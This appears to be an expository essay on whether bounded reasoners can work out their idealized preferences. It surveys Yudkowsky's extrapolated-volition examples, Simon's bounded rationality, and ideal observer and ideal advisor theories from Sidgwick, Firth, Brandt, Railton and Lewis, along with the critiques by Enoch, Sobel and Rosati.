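# Whether limited reasoners can work out their own idealized preferences

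## What it means to extrapolate one's own preferences

Extrapolating a person's preferences means working out what that person would want if they knew more, reasoned better or had reflected for longer. Many philosophers define what is good for someone in terms of these hypothetical wants, and some AI researchers have proposed building machines that act on them. But the person who describes the improved self and predicts what it would want usually has none of the improvements. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether extrapolation can work under those conditions.

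In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gives a case where extrapolating a preference looks easy. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two closed boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this can say fairly accurately that Fred wants box B.

Yudkowsky offers several accounts of what would be wrong with giving Fred box A. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it, and he would later wish he had picked the other box. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and he would have asked for box B had he known the diamond was there. The extrapolation is safe largely because box B is the right choice on all these accounts. It also requires little change to Fred, since the imagined Fred has one more true belief and cares about exactly what the real one cares about. Anyone who doubts the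 result can tell Fred where the diamond is and see which box he asks for.

### Moving away from the boxes

Small changes make the case harder. Suppose Fred has all the facts but has reasoned badly. He plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought he would find a much simpler method. He would probably see at once that the simpler plan is better, so extrapolating his preference still looks safe.

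Next, suppose Fred has never tasted pineapple and has no wish to, but would love it if he tried it. The philosopher David Sobel gives this example in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), and he thinks eating pineapple could benefit such a person even though he doesn't want it. This time, extrapolating Fred's preferences adds a desire he did not have.

Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need knowledge of whole disciplines, new skills, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps a better brain. Even a crash course would take years. Yudkowsky expects that Fred's different possible future selves would write different programs, and he wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of those selves. Some of Fred's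 preferences can still be identified. He may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want an AI to cover the solar system with them.

The last change is to Fred's character. Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalization for his hatred of Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred would be horrified by the plan if his hatred were reduced, and concludes that killing Steve is not part of what Fred wants in the extended sense. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends on siding with one part of Fred against another, which the example of the boxes did not require.

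Yudkowsky calls what increases along this series *distance*. At short distance, the person would readily agree with the result once someone explained it. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect, and at long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. He puts the Steve case at medium distance, though he suspects it would feel no stranger than the diamond case if people routinely edited their own characters. He recommends that friends stop at short distance in their ordinary dealings, because people extrapolate one another badly and are too fond of meddling in other people's lives for their own good.

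### Terms, and the bounded reasoner

A person's *actual preferences* are what they want or value with their present knowledge and reasoning. Their *idealized preferences* are what they would want if their knowledge, reasoning or character were improved in some stated way. An *idealization procedure* is the rule or process that leads from the actual person to the improved one, and the *specifier* is whoever chooses and describes that procedure.

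Idealization and extrapolation are closely related, but crazy88, who co-wrote the LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, distinguishes them by how the improved person comes about. An idealized agent has certain ideal traits, such as knowing every logical truth, and it does not matter how the agent got them. An extrapolated agent is what the actual person would become by going through particular changes or experiences, so extrapolating means following those changes step by step from the person as they are now. The resulting agent need not be ideal in any respect.

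The specifier is usually a *bounded reasoner*, someone with limited information, memory, computing power and time. The idea comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. His *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978) describes the classical model of rational choice, in which a chooser knows all the options, can work out what follows from each, is certain how they will evaluate those consequences now and later, and can compare them all on one scale. Real people do not fully meet any of these conditions. They search through options and stop at the first one that meets a standard they have set, which Simon called *satisficing*. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he cut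 the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100. He also remarked in that paper, more importantly for preferences, that a creature does not know how much it likes cheese until it has eaten some.

Gathering more facts solves only part of this problem. Most formal theories of decision assume that people know everything that follows logically from what they already believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage on an odd result of this assumption. To obey the theory, a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Similarly, someone who asks what they would value after thinking through every argument may already have all the premises and still be unable to work out the conclusion.

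### Specification, prediction and authority

An appeal to an improved self can fail in three separate ways.

*Specification* is the question of which idealization procedure is right. crazy88 gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and would do well to look up the session times. If the test is what they would want when fully informed, the test fails, because a fully informed person already knows the times and has no reason to look them up. The usual repair is to ask what the informed self would *advise* the uninformed one to do. This mistake is easy to catch because checking the times is obviously sensible, but when nobody knows the right answer in advance, a bad procedure can be mistaken for a good one. Yudkowsky points out that a person could use the word "extrapolation" for a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

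*Prediction* is the question of what the chosen procedure would output. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that the two are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. Suppose she asks a good question, whether she would still want the marriage if she knew what it would be like, but wrongly answers yes. Fred has the same trouble when he is alone with the boxes. He can specify the right test ("whichever box I would pick if I knew where the diamond was"), but it doesn't help him choose. His case was easy when the helper already knew the answer, but a person who extrapolates their own preferences has no such helper.

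*Authority* is the question of why the output should count for the actual person. For example, a teacher is considering a move to a bank. Having watched friends do it, she correctly expects that after two years she would know both kinds of work from experience, would care more about money than about pupils, and would advise her present self to leave sooner. It is reasonable for her to ask what she would advise after trying both jobs. But if the change in what she cares about would come mostly from two years among colleagues who sneer at teaching, she may have no reason to defer to the person she would become.

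The philosopher Bernard Williams (1981) proposes one condition on authority in *Internal and External Reasons*. He argues that a consideration gives someone a reason to act only if they could arrive at it by sound deliberation from something they already care about. His example is Owen Wingrave, from a Henry James story, whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about leads there, so on Williams's account he has no such reason. The condition works well against ends that other people try to impose, but it is less help to the teacher, who presumably already cares a little about money.

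### Do idealized preferences make things good, or only indicate it?

How much a mistake matters depends on what idealized preferences are supposed to do. Suppose Fred's better-informed self would want him to learn to swim. On the *constitutive reading*, that fact makes swimming good for Fred. On the *evidential reading*, if swimming is good for him, it is good for some other reason, and the informed self's wish is evidence of that, as a doctor's opinion is evidence of illness. Sobel distinguishes desires that ground a person's good from desires that merely track it. The two readings can agree about every case and still differ about which fact explains the other.

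The evidential reading gives an obvious motive for idealizing. Sobel reports the philosopher David Enoch's argument that charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the reading on the watch *made* it a certain time, a flat battery would be no defect. Enoch concludes that most people who hold the constitutive reading have no good reason to improve the desires they start from. Sobel replies that a desire formed on a false picture of something is not, in a sense, a desire for that thing. The woman in his example wants a marriage that is not available. Better information connects her desire to its real object, and this requires no independent fact about what is valuable.

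The reply works well for information about what an option would be like. It is much less clear that the reply covers becoming kinder or calmer, which are the sorts of changes the Steve case needed.

The choice of reading also affects how precisely the ideal self must be specified. As crazy88 observes, anyone who defines a person's good by an ideal self needs a clear and plausible answer in every case, whereas someone using the ideal self to find out what is good for that person can settle for reasonable accuracy. On both readings, though, a bounded person can only guess what their ideal self would want. Even if swimming is good for Fred because he would want it if he were informed, his believing that he would want it doesn't make it good for him.

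### Correcting means and settling ends

The most persuasive examples of extrapolation tend to involve a mistake about means. Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix tonic with petrol, which he believes is gin. Williams thinks the man has no reason to drink it, although the man believes he does. crazy88's version uses a glass of bleach that looks like water. In both cases, the correction replaces one false belief and leaves the want unchanged, and that want provides a test of success that the actual person already accepts. Even so, Williams thinks we should say that a person already has a reason they don't know about only if the missing fact is "fairly close and immediate" in its bearing on what they do. Otherwise, it is better to say only that they *would* have a reason if they knew.

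A person's ends can conflict, as in Simon's example of someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige, with no common unit for the four. Complete information about both jobs could leave the choice as open as before. The improved self would have to supply weights that the actual person lacks, and the person has no further want, agreed beforehand, to check them against.

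The boundary between the two kinds of case is not sharp. The man who never wanted pineapple seems to gain a new end, but one could also say that he always wanted enjoyable food and was wrong about how to get it. Sobel discusses a view of this sort, held by Donald Hubin, on which disappointment shows that the person never had the basic desire they thought they had.

In Milwaukee in the 1930s, Simon saw a disagreement about ends that looked like one about means. Two officials who ran the city's playgrounds together appeared to agree on their aims, yet they fought constantly over how to split the budget between maintenance and play supervision. Nobody could measure what each activity contributed, so each man relied on his own idea of a playground. One saw it as a green space in a crowded city, and the other as a place where children played together under adult guidance. Reasoning more carefully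 from the goal they seemed to share might not have ended the quarrel.

### Where different routes lead

A person's reflection shows *path dependence* if the answer they reach depends on the order in which they consider the same material. Tasting ice cream is a mild case. Sobel notes that a careful test of someone's favorite flavor would vary the order of tasting, so that lingering toothpaste does not spoil whichever one comes first. This is easy to correct because everyone agrees that toothpaste distorts the taste. But if someone's conclusions depend on which of two political philosophers they read first, nobody knows which order distorts their judgment.

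A bounded reasoner who satisfices, taking the first acceptable option, may choose differently if the options arrive in a different order. In Simon's example, a chess player with several ways to force checkmate takes the first one found, so an observer cannot predict which it will be without knowing the order of search. Simon adds that standards of acceptability rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. He was describing choices among actions, but if people also settle on values by stopping at the first view that seems good enough, the values they settle on will also depend on the order in which they consider the candidates.

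*Convergence* is the opposite result, in which different routes, procedures or people arrive at the same or similar values. One person's routes may all lead to similar values that are still far from everyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) describes a disagreement about convergence between people. Michael Smith holds that all agents, whatever they wanted at first, would come to have the same desires if they had full information and resolved their inner conflicts. Richard Joyce replies that their final desires would depend on the ones they started with. Convergence would make it less important to specify the procedure exactly, since a slightly wrong one would give nearly the right output. It would not settle whether the resulting values have authority, because every route might share the same bias.

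### What "validly" could demand

Under the strictest standard, a person extrapolates preferences validly only if they could not be wrong. Even Fred's helper fails this standard, since someone may have moved the diamond.

A more ordinary standard is reliability, meaning that the method gives the right answer in most cases of a given kind. Measuring reliability requires cases with known answers, which include the boxes and ice cream examples but not the hunter-gatherer's AI program.

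The standard that looks weakest requires only that people do better by acting on their best guess about their idealized preferences than by acting on their present ones. A method that is right six times in ten would be a poor guide by most measures, but it would still be worth using if unexamined preferences were right four times in ten. A reliable method can fail this standard, however, because one that is right nine times in ten and ruinous the tenth could be worse than no method at all. Partly for this reason, Yudkowsky would require much more predictability before acting on a distant self's positive wish than before heeding its warning.

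Simon's work bears on which standard is appropriate because it distinguishes how a creature should act given its limits from how it might overcome them and act in a way that looks rational "from the mountain-top of a more complete model". The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a related point about arithmetic, where Peano's axioms are the standard for whether a sum is correct but are useless as advice on teaching children to add. An account of idealized preferences could likewise be correct but give a person with limited reasoning almost nothing to act on.

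The standards also require different evidence. One well-constructed counterexample refutes a claim to certainty, but not the comparative claim. Testing that requires finding out how well people do when they try to extrapolate their own preferences.

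## Theories that define value by an idealized judge

Researchers must define an idealization before they can measure how well people predict their idealized preferences. Philosophers have written several exact definitions, and most belong to one of two families. An *ideal observer* is an impartial, fully informed judge whose reactions determine what is morally right. An *ideal advisor* is an improved version of a particular person, and its wishes determine only what is good for that person. Both kinds of theory usually adopt the constitutive reading, on which the judge's verdict makes something right or good.

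### Sidgwick's forecast

Sobel credits John Stuart Mill with inspiring the advisor family. Under Mill's test, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one of them for itself, that option is better for them. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave a more careful definition.

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, starts from Hobbes's claim that people call good whatever they desire. He objects that a man may want champagne although he knows it will disagree with him. The man has foreseen the illness but has not "fore-felt" it, so his knowledge does little to weaken the desire. Even something with no bad effects may disappoint him when he gets it. Sidgwick concludes that a man's desires show only what appears good to him. What is really desirable is what he would desire if he thought he could get it and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it. Sidgwick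 includes the condition about getting it because prudent people stop longing for fine weather or great wealth without thinking them any less good.

That definition covers a single good taken by itself. Sidgwick defines a man's future good on the whole as what he would *now* desire if he accurately foresaw, and adequately imagined, the consequences of every course open to him. Sidgwick rejects the test of whether the man will later regret his choice, because some conduct changes what people want. A man may sink into the life of a "contented pig" and die without regrets, when he could have been something better.

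This gives the man perfect foresight and imagination but leaves him with his present character. It would help the teacher considering a move to a bank, because the love of money she would later acquire doesn't count in deciding whether she should acquire it. It doesn't help someone whose earlier choices have already made him a contented pig, because his present desires may favor that life however well he foresees the alternatives.

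Sidgwick himself thought the definition intelligible but found it "somewhat paradoxical" to suppose that people mean anything so elaborate when they talk about their good. He thought it closer to common sense to say that a person's good is what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason. Applying that version requires a standard of reason as well as a forecast of what the person would desire.

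### Firth's ideal observer

The American philosopher Roderick Firth gave the best-known definition of moral rightness in terms of an ideal judge in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). On his analysis, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly with approval. The observer has six traits:

- It is omniscient about all facts that are not ethical. Firth left out the ethical ones because an observer who consulted a list of right acts would make the definition circular.
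- It is omnipercipient, meaning that it can imagine all these facts, and the results of every possible act, as vividly as if it were perceiving them.
- It is disinterested. It may want children to thrive, but it has no special wish that its own should.
- It is dispassionate, so it is free of emotions such as jealousy and personal hatred.
- It is consistent, and reacts to the same act in the same way every time.
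- It is otherwise normal.

Firth's observer lacks human ignorance, dullness of imagination, favoritism and fickleness, but is "otherwise normal." Firth needed this last condition because a being could know every fact, picture every consequence, favor nobody and still feel nothing about suffering. With ordinary human psychology, the observer feels about cruelty roughly as people do. It is hard to say exactly what "otherwise normal" leaves in place, because someone with no special affection for their own children is already unusual.

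Richard Brandt, who defended a similar theory, objected in 1955 that two observers might meet all of Firth's conditions and still disagree. Normal people differ in temperament and upbringing. Two observers could know everything about a broken promise and have no stake in it, yet one might be appalled and the other indifferent.

Firth can keep the word "any" and accept that when observers disagree, the act is neither right nor wrong in his sense. This matters little if such disagreements are rare, but if they are common, few moral claims will be true. Alternatively, he can add traits to the definition until the observers agree. Campbell (2018) defends a later theory with a spectator who is properly informed, rational and benevolent but "otherwise minimal". Including benevolence makes explicit the concern for others that Firth left to the requirement that the observer be normal. Anyone who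 includes it must then define it, and people who disagree about morality may disagree about that definition too.

Firth could also let each speaker refer to observers of their own sort. But then two people who argue about an act could both be right, because they would be talking about different observers. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's original version, arguing that an absolute standard lets his theory explain how people genuinely disagree.

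Even if all ideal observers agreed, ordinary people would have to predict their verdict, and the philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord doubts that they can. An omniscient observer would take account of subtle, long-term effects that nobody knows about. People guess differently about those effects, so they would also guess differently about the observer's verdict and have no shared standard they could use.

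Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that people can predict a reaction without sharing the point of view behind it, just as they can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation. Firth was saying what rightness is, and he did not tell anyone to make decisions by pretending to be omniscient. People can use any reliable method, such as talking to others who notice their biases, and they do not need to be certain.

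Kawall also considers whether an ideal observer's view of a white lie might depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. He sees no reason to expect this, because admirable and well-informed people ignore such things. His example of such a person is Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house in New York for homeless people during the Depression. He thinks her commitments are good evidence of what a virtuous ideal observer would approve of.

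The comparison with bats omits the fact that zoologists learn to predict bats by watching them and finding out when they have guessed wrong. Nobody has watched an ideal observer, so Kawall has to assume that further knowledge would not much change the judgments of people like Day. That is easy to believe about torture, one of his examples, but harder to believe about questions on which decent and well-informed people already disagree.

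### Desires that survive the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt later described a procedure that a living person could at least begin, which he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. The person repeatedly brings relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the times when they bear on a desire. Nobody may influence the person with praise, threats or moral language. Brandt counted a desire as rational if and only if it would survive this process. He wanted such a test partly because he distrusted methods that start from people's existing moral convictions.

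The procedure uses only facts supported by the science and public evidence of the person's own time, so it does not require omniscience. It also works through ordinary learning and keeps the person's history. Suppose a dog bit a woman when she was four, and she has avoided dogs ever since. If she often reminds herself how rarely dogs bite, her aversion may wear off. But if the fear is too deep for repetition to shift, it passes Brandt's test and counts as rational, because the procedure can't distinguish a desire that deserves to survive from one that is merely hard to change.

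John Rawls applied a similar idea to whole lives in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He held that a person's good depends on the plan of life they would choose with full awareness of the relevant facts and after careful thought about the consequences. He advised people who fall far short of those conditions to keep deliberating until the likely improvement in the plan is no longer worth the time and effort. A person can therefore plan sensibly and still miss the plan that is best for them.

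The economist John Harsanyi wanted preferences that a utilitarian could add up across a society. He distinguished the preferences people show in their behavior from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Before adding up these true preferences, he excluded any that came from sadism, envy or malice. This step would exclude Fred's wish to kill Steve even if the wish survived full information and careful reasoning. Harsanyi evidently did not expect these conditions to remove every preference he thought should not count. His definition also leaves whoever specifies the idealization to decide which state of mind best suits rational choice.

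### From the ideal self's wants to its advice

Peter Railton developed the advisor model in the 1986 essay *Moral Realism*, reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (Railton 2003). The model begins with an actual person, A, and an improved version, A+. A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, makes no mistakes in choosing means to ends, and has full information about A's body, mind, history and circumstances and the laws that govern them. Something is good for A if A+ would want A to want it, or more generally to seek it, supposing A+ were about to be in A's position.

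Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his idealized self, knows this and how unpleasant Lonnie would find the alternative. He would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids.

Asking Lonnie-Plus, Lonnie's idealized self, what he wants to drink would be no help, because he is not thirsty. The problem goes beyond the filmgoer who needs to look up session times, because full information can change tastes as well as supply facts. Suppose a man enjoys cheap red wine and can't afford anything else. His ideal self knows exactly what every wine tastes like and now finds the cheap red undrinkable. The ideal self wants an expensive Burgundy for himself. But if he were to return to the man's own palate and income, he would probably want to keep drinking the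 cheap red and avoid tasting better wines.

The advisor model gets such cases right because the judge doesn't have A's limits but takes them into account. It also makes prediction harder, because the man has to guess what he would think with perfect knowledge, and then what his perfectly informed self would recommend to someone without that knowledge.

Railton thinks people can often learn what is good for them without working out what an idealized version of themselves would want. In his example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill and drinks milk, which makes him feel worse. He then buys some 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, and by the next morning he feels much better. After several such trips, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, though he may never find out why they help. Railton calls this process the wants/interests mechanism. He argues that creatures who could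 not adjust their wants to their basic needs through experience would not have survived long.

Railton himself says the mechanism is unreliable. It works less well when the effects of a choice are indirect, and many people live a normal life without discovering some of their most basic interests. Culture helps by passing on what earlier generations learned, but it also teaches people to want things that are bad for them. He draws predictions from the theory, including that people will usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do, and that agreement will be greatest where people are most alike and trial and error works well. He does not claim to know they are true. Lonnie can tell within hours how his stomach has reacted, and he can try again on another trip. Someone who wonders whether to have children gets slower and more confusing feedback, and can't try both options from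 the same starting point.

### Lewis and full imaginative acquaintance

Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value* (first published in 1989), removes fewer of the judge's limits. He says that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. This definition is incomplete until it specifies what valuing is, which things can be values, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily.

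For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict who craves a drug but wishes the craving would go away desires the drug without valuing it. Lewis's ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, so a person can investigate whether they value it by imagining it as thoroughly as possible and seeing whether they want to want it. Sobel points out that Lewis requires accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Williams requires even less. In his example, a man who wants gin and mistakes petrol for it only has to lose that false belief.

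A small idealization is easier to approximate, but its result depends more on what people already happen to be like. Lewis admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if people had been differently disposed. Brandt's worry about Firth's observers also applies to the question of who "we" are in Lewis's definition. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes nonconvergence as a recurring problem for theories of this type. If two people have imagined the same life equally well and only one wants to want it, Lewis's definition gives no single answer until someone decides whether "we" includes them both.

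### Why improve the judge at all?

All these theorists assume that an improved judge has more authority than the person as they are. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks what justifies this assumption. He compares idealizing a judge to repairing a watch, which is worth doing only because the time does not depend on the watch. The comparison is part of a longer argument that Sobel presents as a dilemma. Anyone who bases a person's good on desire has an obvious reason to use actual desires, since those are what move the person, but actual desires give wrong answers, as with the woman who wants a doomed marriage. Informed desires give better answers, but Enoch thinks the only good reason to use them is that they are better at detecting value that exists independently of them.

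Another motive Enoch considers for idealizing is that idealized theories give the right answers. He thinks this is not enough, because someone could in principle construct many theories that do so. Lewis suggested a further motive, that idealizing matches what people do, since they try to imagine something more fully when they are unsure whether it would be good for them. Enoch agrees that people do this, but he thinks the reason is that they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to discover.

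Sobel says his argument does not apply to theorists who regard ordinary thinking about value as confused and offer a partial replacement for it. This is a large concession, since he counts Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Williams among them.

Sobel's main reply, based on Sidgwick's perfect forecast, is that better information connects a desire to its real object. Enoch is right that improving a procedure makes sense when there is an independent fact to get right, but that fact can be what pineapple tastes like rather than whether pineapple is good. An experimenter can design a double-blind test of someone's favorite ice cream without having a view about which flavor should win.

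He also doubts that theorists chose full information to get answers they already believed in. Critics constantly complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want, and anyone trying to rig a procedure would have picked one with more predictable results.

Sobel also rejects Enoch's claim that actual desires are the natural starting point. Railton wants a person's good to be something they would not find alien, and Enoch thinks Railton should therefore have stuck to what the person actually wants. Sobel replies that visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and they do not find the desires they form on hearing the answer threateningly alien. The recommendation only has to appeal to tastes they have.

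Sobel defends idealization only as a way to get a better idea of what an option would be like, so his defense supports some of these theories more than others. It supports Lewis's imaginative acquaintance and much of Railton's full information. It gives no obvious support to Firth's impartiality, since someone who cares most about their own children may know very well what every option is like. Sobel mentions a broader defense, that desires formed with all the facts are more rational, but sets it aside because it fits poorly with Lewis and Williams, who require less than all the facts. He also accepts that an idealization loses its rationale to the extent that it can't provide a perfect forecast of what an option would be like. In the 1990s he and Connie Rosati argued that no single person could have such a forecast for every life open to them.

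Enoch must also concede that the watch example shows only that people improve a procedure when they want it to track something, not that they must want it to track value. He still defended his challenge in a reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks both sides have missed a distinction between the different roles idealization can play in a theory based on a person's attitudes. He argues that the basic idea behind such theories does require idealizing, but not in the way most of their supporters have supposed.

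Railton's theory is hard to place in this dispute. He says that Lonnie has an interest in clear liquids because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings, not because Lonnie-Plus, his informed counterpart, would want him to drink them. Lonnie-Plus's wants therefore seem to reliably indicate what is good for Lonnie without determining it. However, nothing about the facts of dehydration marks them as Lonnie's good, and Railton picks them out by asking which facts an informed Lonnie would take into account.

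Zhuang (2025) pursues this point in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie as a means to health, so Zhuang considers things that are good for their own sake. Suppose that listening to music is good in itself for David, who is miserable abroad. He wants to turn on the radio, unaware that there is a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang asks how we could know that David-Plus would want him to go to the festival.

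Zhuang argues that if nothing explains the personal desire the theory depends on, the theory is circular. If David's present love of music explains it, then his good depends on his state of mind, and the theory can't cover people who have never heard music but would adore it. If what David would love once idealized explains it, a David who feels nothing for music may have no reason to care.

Railton can answer much of this. There may be a fact about what David-Plus would want even if nobody can work it out. Railton also claimed only that a person's good is independent of their opinions about it, not that it is independent of their psychology. The facts he counts include Lonnie's ability to acquire new tastes, so they can include David's present capacity to love music he has not heard. David-Plus can then appeal to something in the actual David. It is less clear how much weight each capacity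 should have when David has many. With different experiences he might come to love music, gambling or solitude, and Railton's theory leaves David-Plus to rank them.

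## Whether a fully informed version of a person could exist and speak for that person

Railton's theory needs an advisor who understands every life Lonnie could lead and can rank those lives on Lonnie's behalf. In the mid-1990s several philosophers doubted that anyone could do both. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach "unworkable", though he defended idealization against Enoch fifteen years later. According to gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an online survey of the debate, Sobel was puzzled that critics of utilitarianism argued mostly about how to add up the value of different people's lives, because he thought it at least as doubtful that anyone could judge a single life.

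### Too many voices

Sobel's first objection is that people change, so each person has many possible advisors. A woman might care most about dancing at twenty and about her garden at fifty. Even with full information, her twenty-year-old and fifty-year-old selves may still disagree about how she should spend her thirties.

crazy88 goes through the obvious answers. Choosing one age looks arbitrary. Combining the advisors requires some way to weigh one against another, which is as hard as comparing the well-being of two different people. Anyone who thinks the advisors would all agree has to argue for it. Sidgwick's definition avoids the problem for a decision the woman makes today, because it consults only what she would now desire. But then her advisor changes as she does, and at fifty she may have an advisor who condemns the sacrifices that the earlier one recommended.

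A commenter on gwern's survey, torekp, suggests accepting that informed versions of a person may disagree. If some prefer life A and others prefer life B, perhaps neither life is better, just as a definition of baldness doesn't have to classify every head. This leaves few questions unanswered if the versions seldom disagree, but if they disagree about most large decisions, the person gets no answer where they most wanted one. crazy88 would have the versions vote and trade in a kind of parliament, a proposal designed for machines.

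### Living every life

Sobel's next two objections depend on the claims that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience a second as someone who had known only the second would.

Suppose a man could have entered a monastery as a boy or become a touring musician. On Sobel's view, no description would tell his fully informed advisor what forty years of silence are like, so the advisor has to live through them. If the advisor has already lived as a musician, he will arrive at the monastery missing the applause and will learn what monastic life is like for a retired performer. If he lives as a monk first, the same problem arises when he becomes a musician. Baker gives a short version of the worry in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*: a fully informed agent could not know what it is like to be surprised, and so would not be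 fully informed.

Sobel thinks the best remedy is for the advisor to live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But an advisor who remembers thousands of lives has an outlook unlike any he had while living them. He may remember being content in a monastery but no longer understand why. Sobel also suspects that the process would drive him insane. A defender can stipulate that the advisor stays sane, but perhaps nobody similar enough to the actual person to speak for him could stay sane.

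Don Loeb, who published a similar critique in 1995, raised more practical difficulties. Learning enough would take many lifetimes, and the advisor's judgments might keep changing as he learned more. Repeating an experience many times could also leave him bored or bitter.

gwern replies that Sobel and Loeb imagine the ideal judge as an overworked human being, and that a sufficiently powerful mind would not have these troubles. This is a good answer to worries about memory and stamina. It's a weaker answer to the pair of claims, because the retired musician misjudges the monastery through having been a musician, and a better memory would only make him miss the applause more.

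gwern also rejects the assumption that the judge must never be wrong. One can construct cases that would defeat any judge using any moral system, so an argument that demands perfection proves too much. On the evidential reading, this seems right. If an advisor's wishes are only evidence of what is good for someone, an advisor who has lived a few hundred lives and remembers them imperfectly is still worth hearing. The constitutive reading has no room for such tolerance. If the advisor's verdict *makes* a life good, there is nothing for the verdict to be slightly wrong about.

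Another commenter, Steven, thought Sobel had to be wrong because some comparisons are easy. If Alice spends her one day of life reading a good book and Bob spends his being beaten up by angry baboons, Steven could say which life was better without living either. gwern answered that anyone can tell that a program containing only the word "halt" will halt, but this does not refute Turing's proof that no general method can tell for every program whether it will halt. Both have a point, because a definition of well-being has to cover hard cases like the monk and the musician, but a person who only hopes to choose better than before can make do with cases more like Alice and Bob.

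### Comparing two lives at a time

Sobel later became more hopeful. In a postscript to the paper's reprint in a 2017 collection, which Bramble describes in a review, he suggests that the advisor may not have to fit every life into one mind, and that comparing lives in pairs might be enough. Stephen Campbell had worked out such a scheme in a 2006 thesis, with a points system for near-ties.

Comparing lives in pairs reduces how much the advisor has to hold in mind. It doesn't answer Sobel's second claim, though, because comparing just two lives, the monastery and the concert tour, is enough to raise the problem.

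Sobel's other suggestion is to measure how good a life is for a person without comparisons, by the percentage of their preferences satisfied within it, such as 74 percent. Bramble doubts that people's preferences about their own lives can have much authority if they know little about the alternatives. A man who had learned to want very little, and got nearly all of it, would score close to 100 percent however much better his life could have been.

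Anton Tupa, whose 2006 dissertation gwern summarizes, thinks an advisor can judge a life by knowing facts about it, without having to live it. This is partly right, since an advisor could know that Fred would love pineapple, and how much, without sharing Fred's sense of taste. But to rank whole lives from such facts, the advisor also needs to know how much enjoyment matters compared with achievement or friendship, and theories of this kind were supposed to leave that to the person's own informed preferences.

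### The advisor who finds the actual person better off dead

Sobel's last objection is that an advisor who has enjoyed unlimited knowledge and powers of thought might regard an ordinary human life as not worth living. He compares the advisor to us after an accident that caused severe mental damage, when we might be too struck by what we had lost to judge fairly what remained. As crazy88 notes, advice to die isn't always mistaken, but Sobel worries that the advisor would give it because the person's actual life is poor by comparison, even if it is good enough in itself.

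Railton's advisor has some protection, since he asks what he would want if he were about to take the actual person's place, with that person's palate and abilities. But Sobel doubts that he could answer that question without bias. gwern dismisses this objection as anthropomorphic. However, the advisor's authority comes from being a version of a particular human being, so we can hardly assume that he has no human reactions.

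### Whether the actual person would care

Connie Rosati published her criticisms in *Ethics* in January 1995, six months after Sobel's, and Norlin (1995) reviewed them soon after. Rosati first assumes that a fully informed advisor is possible and asks why the actual person should listen to the advisor.

Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely tells her friends about their faults. To grasp how much this hurts them, her fully informed advisor has to empathize with them. The advisor wishes she would be gentler, but if the woman herself has no empathy, this may not move her. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate wouldn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it.

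Rosati's argument depends on the claim that something is good for a person only if it connects with what that person can care about. Sarch (2010) examined five arguments she gave for such views and concluded that none succeeds. If he is right, gentleness could be good for the woman although she cannot care about it. But anyone who answers Rosati this way gives up one of the attractions of the advisor theory, since Railton wanted a person's good to be something they would not find alien.

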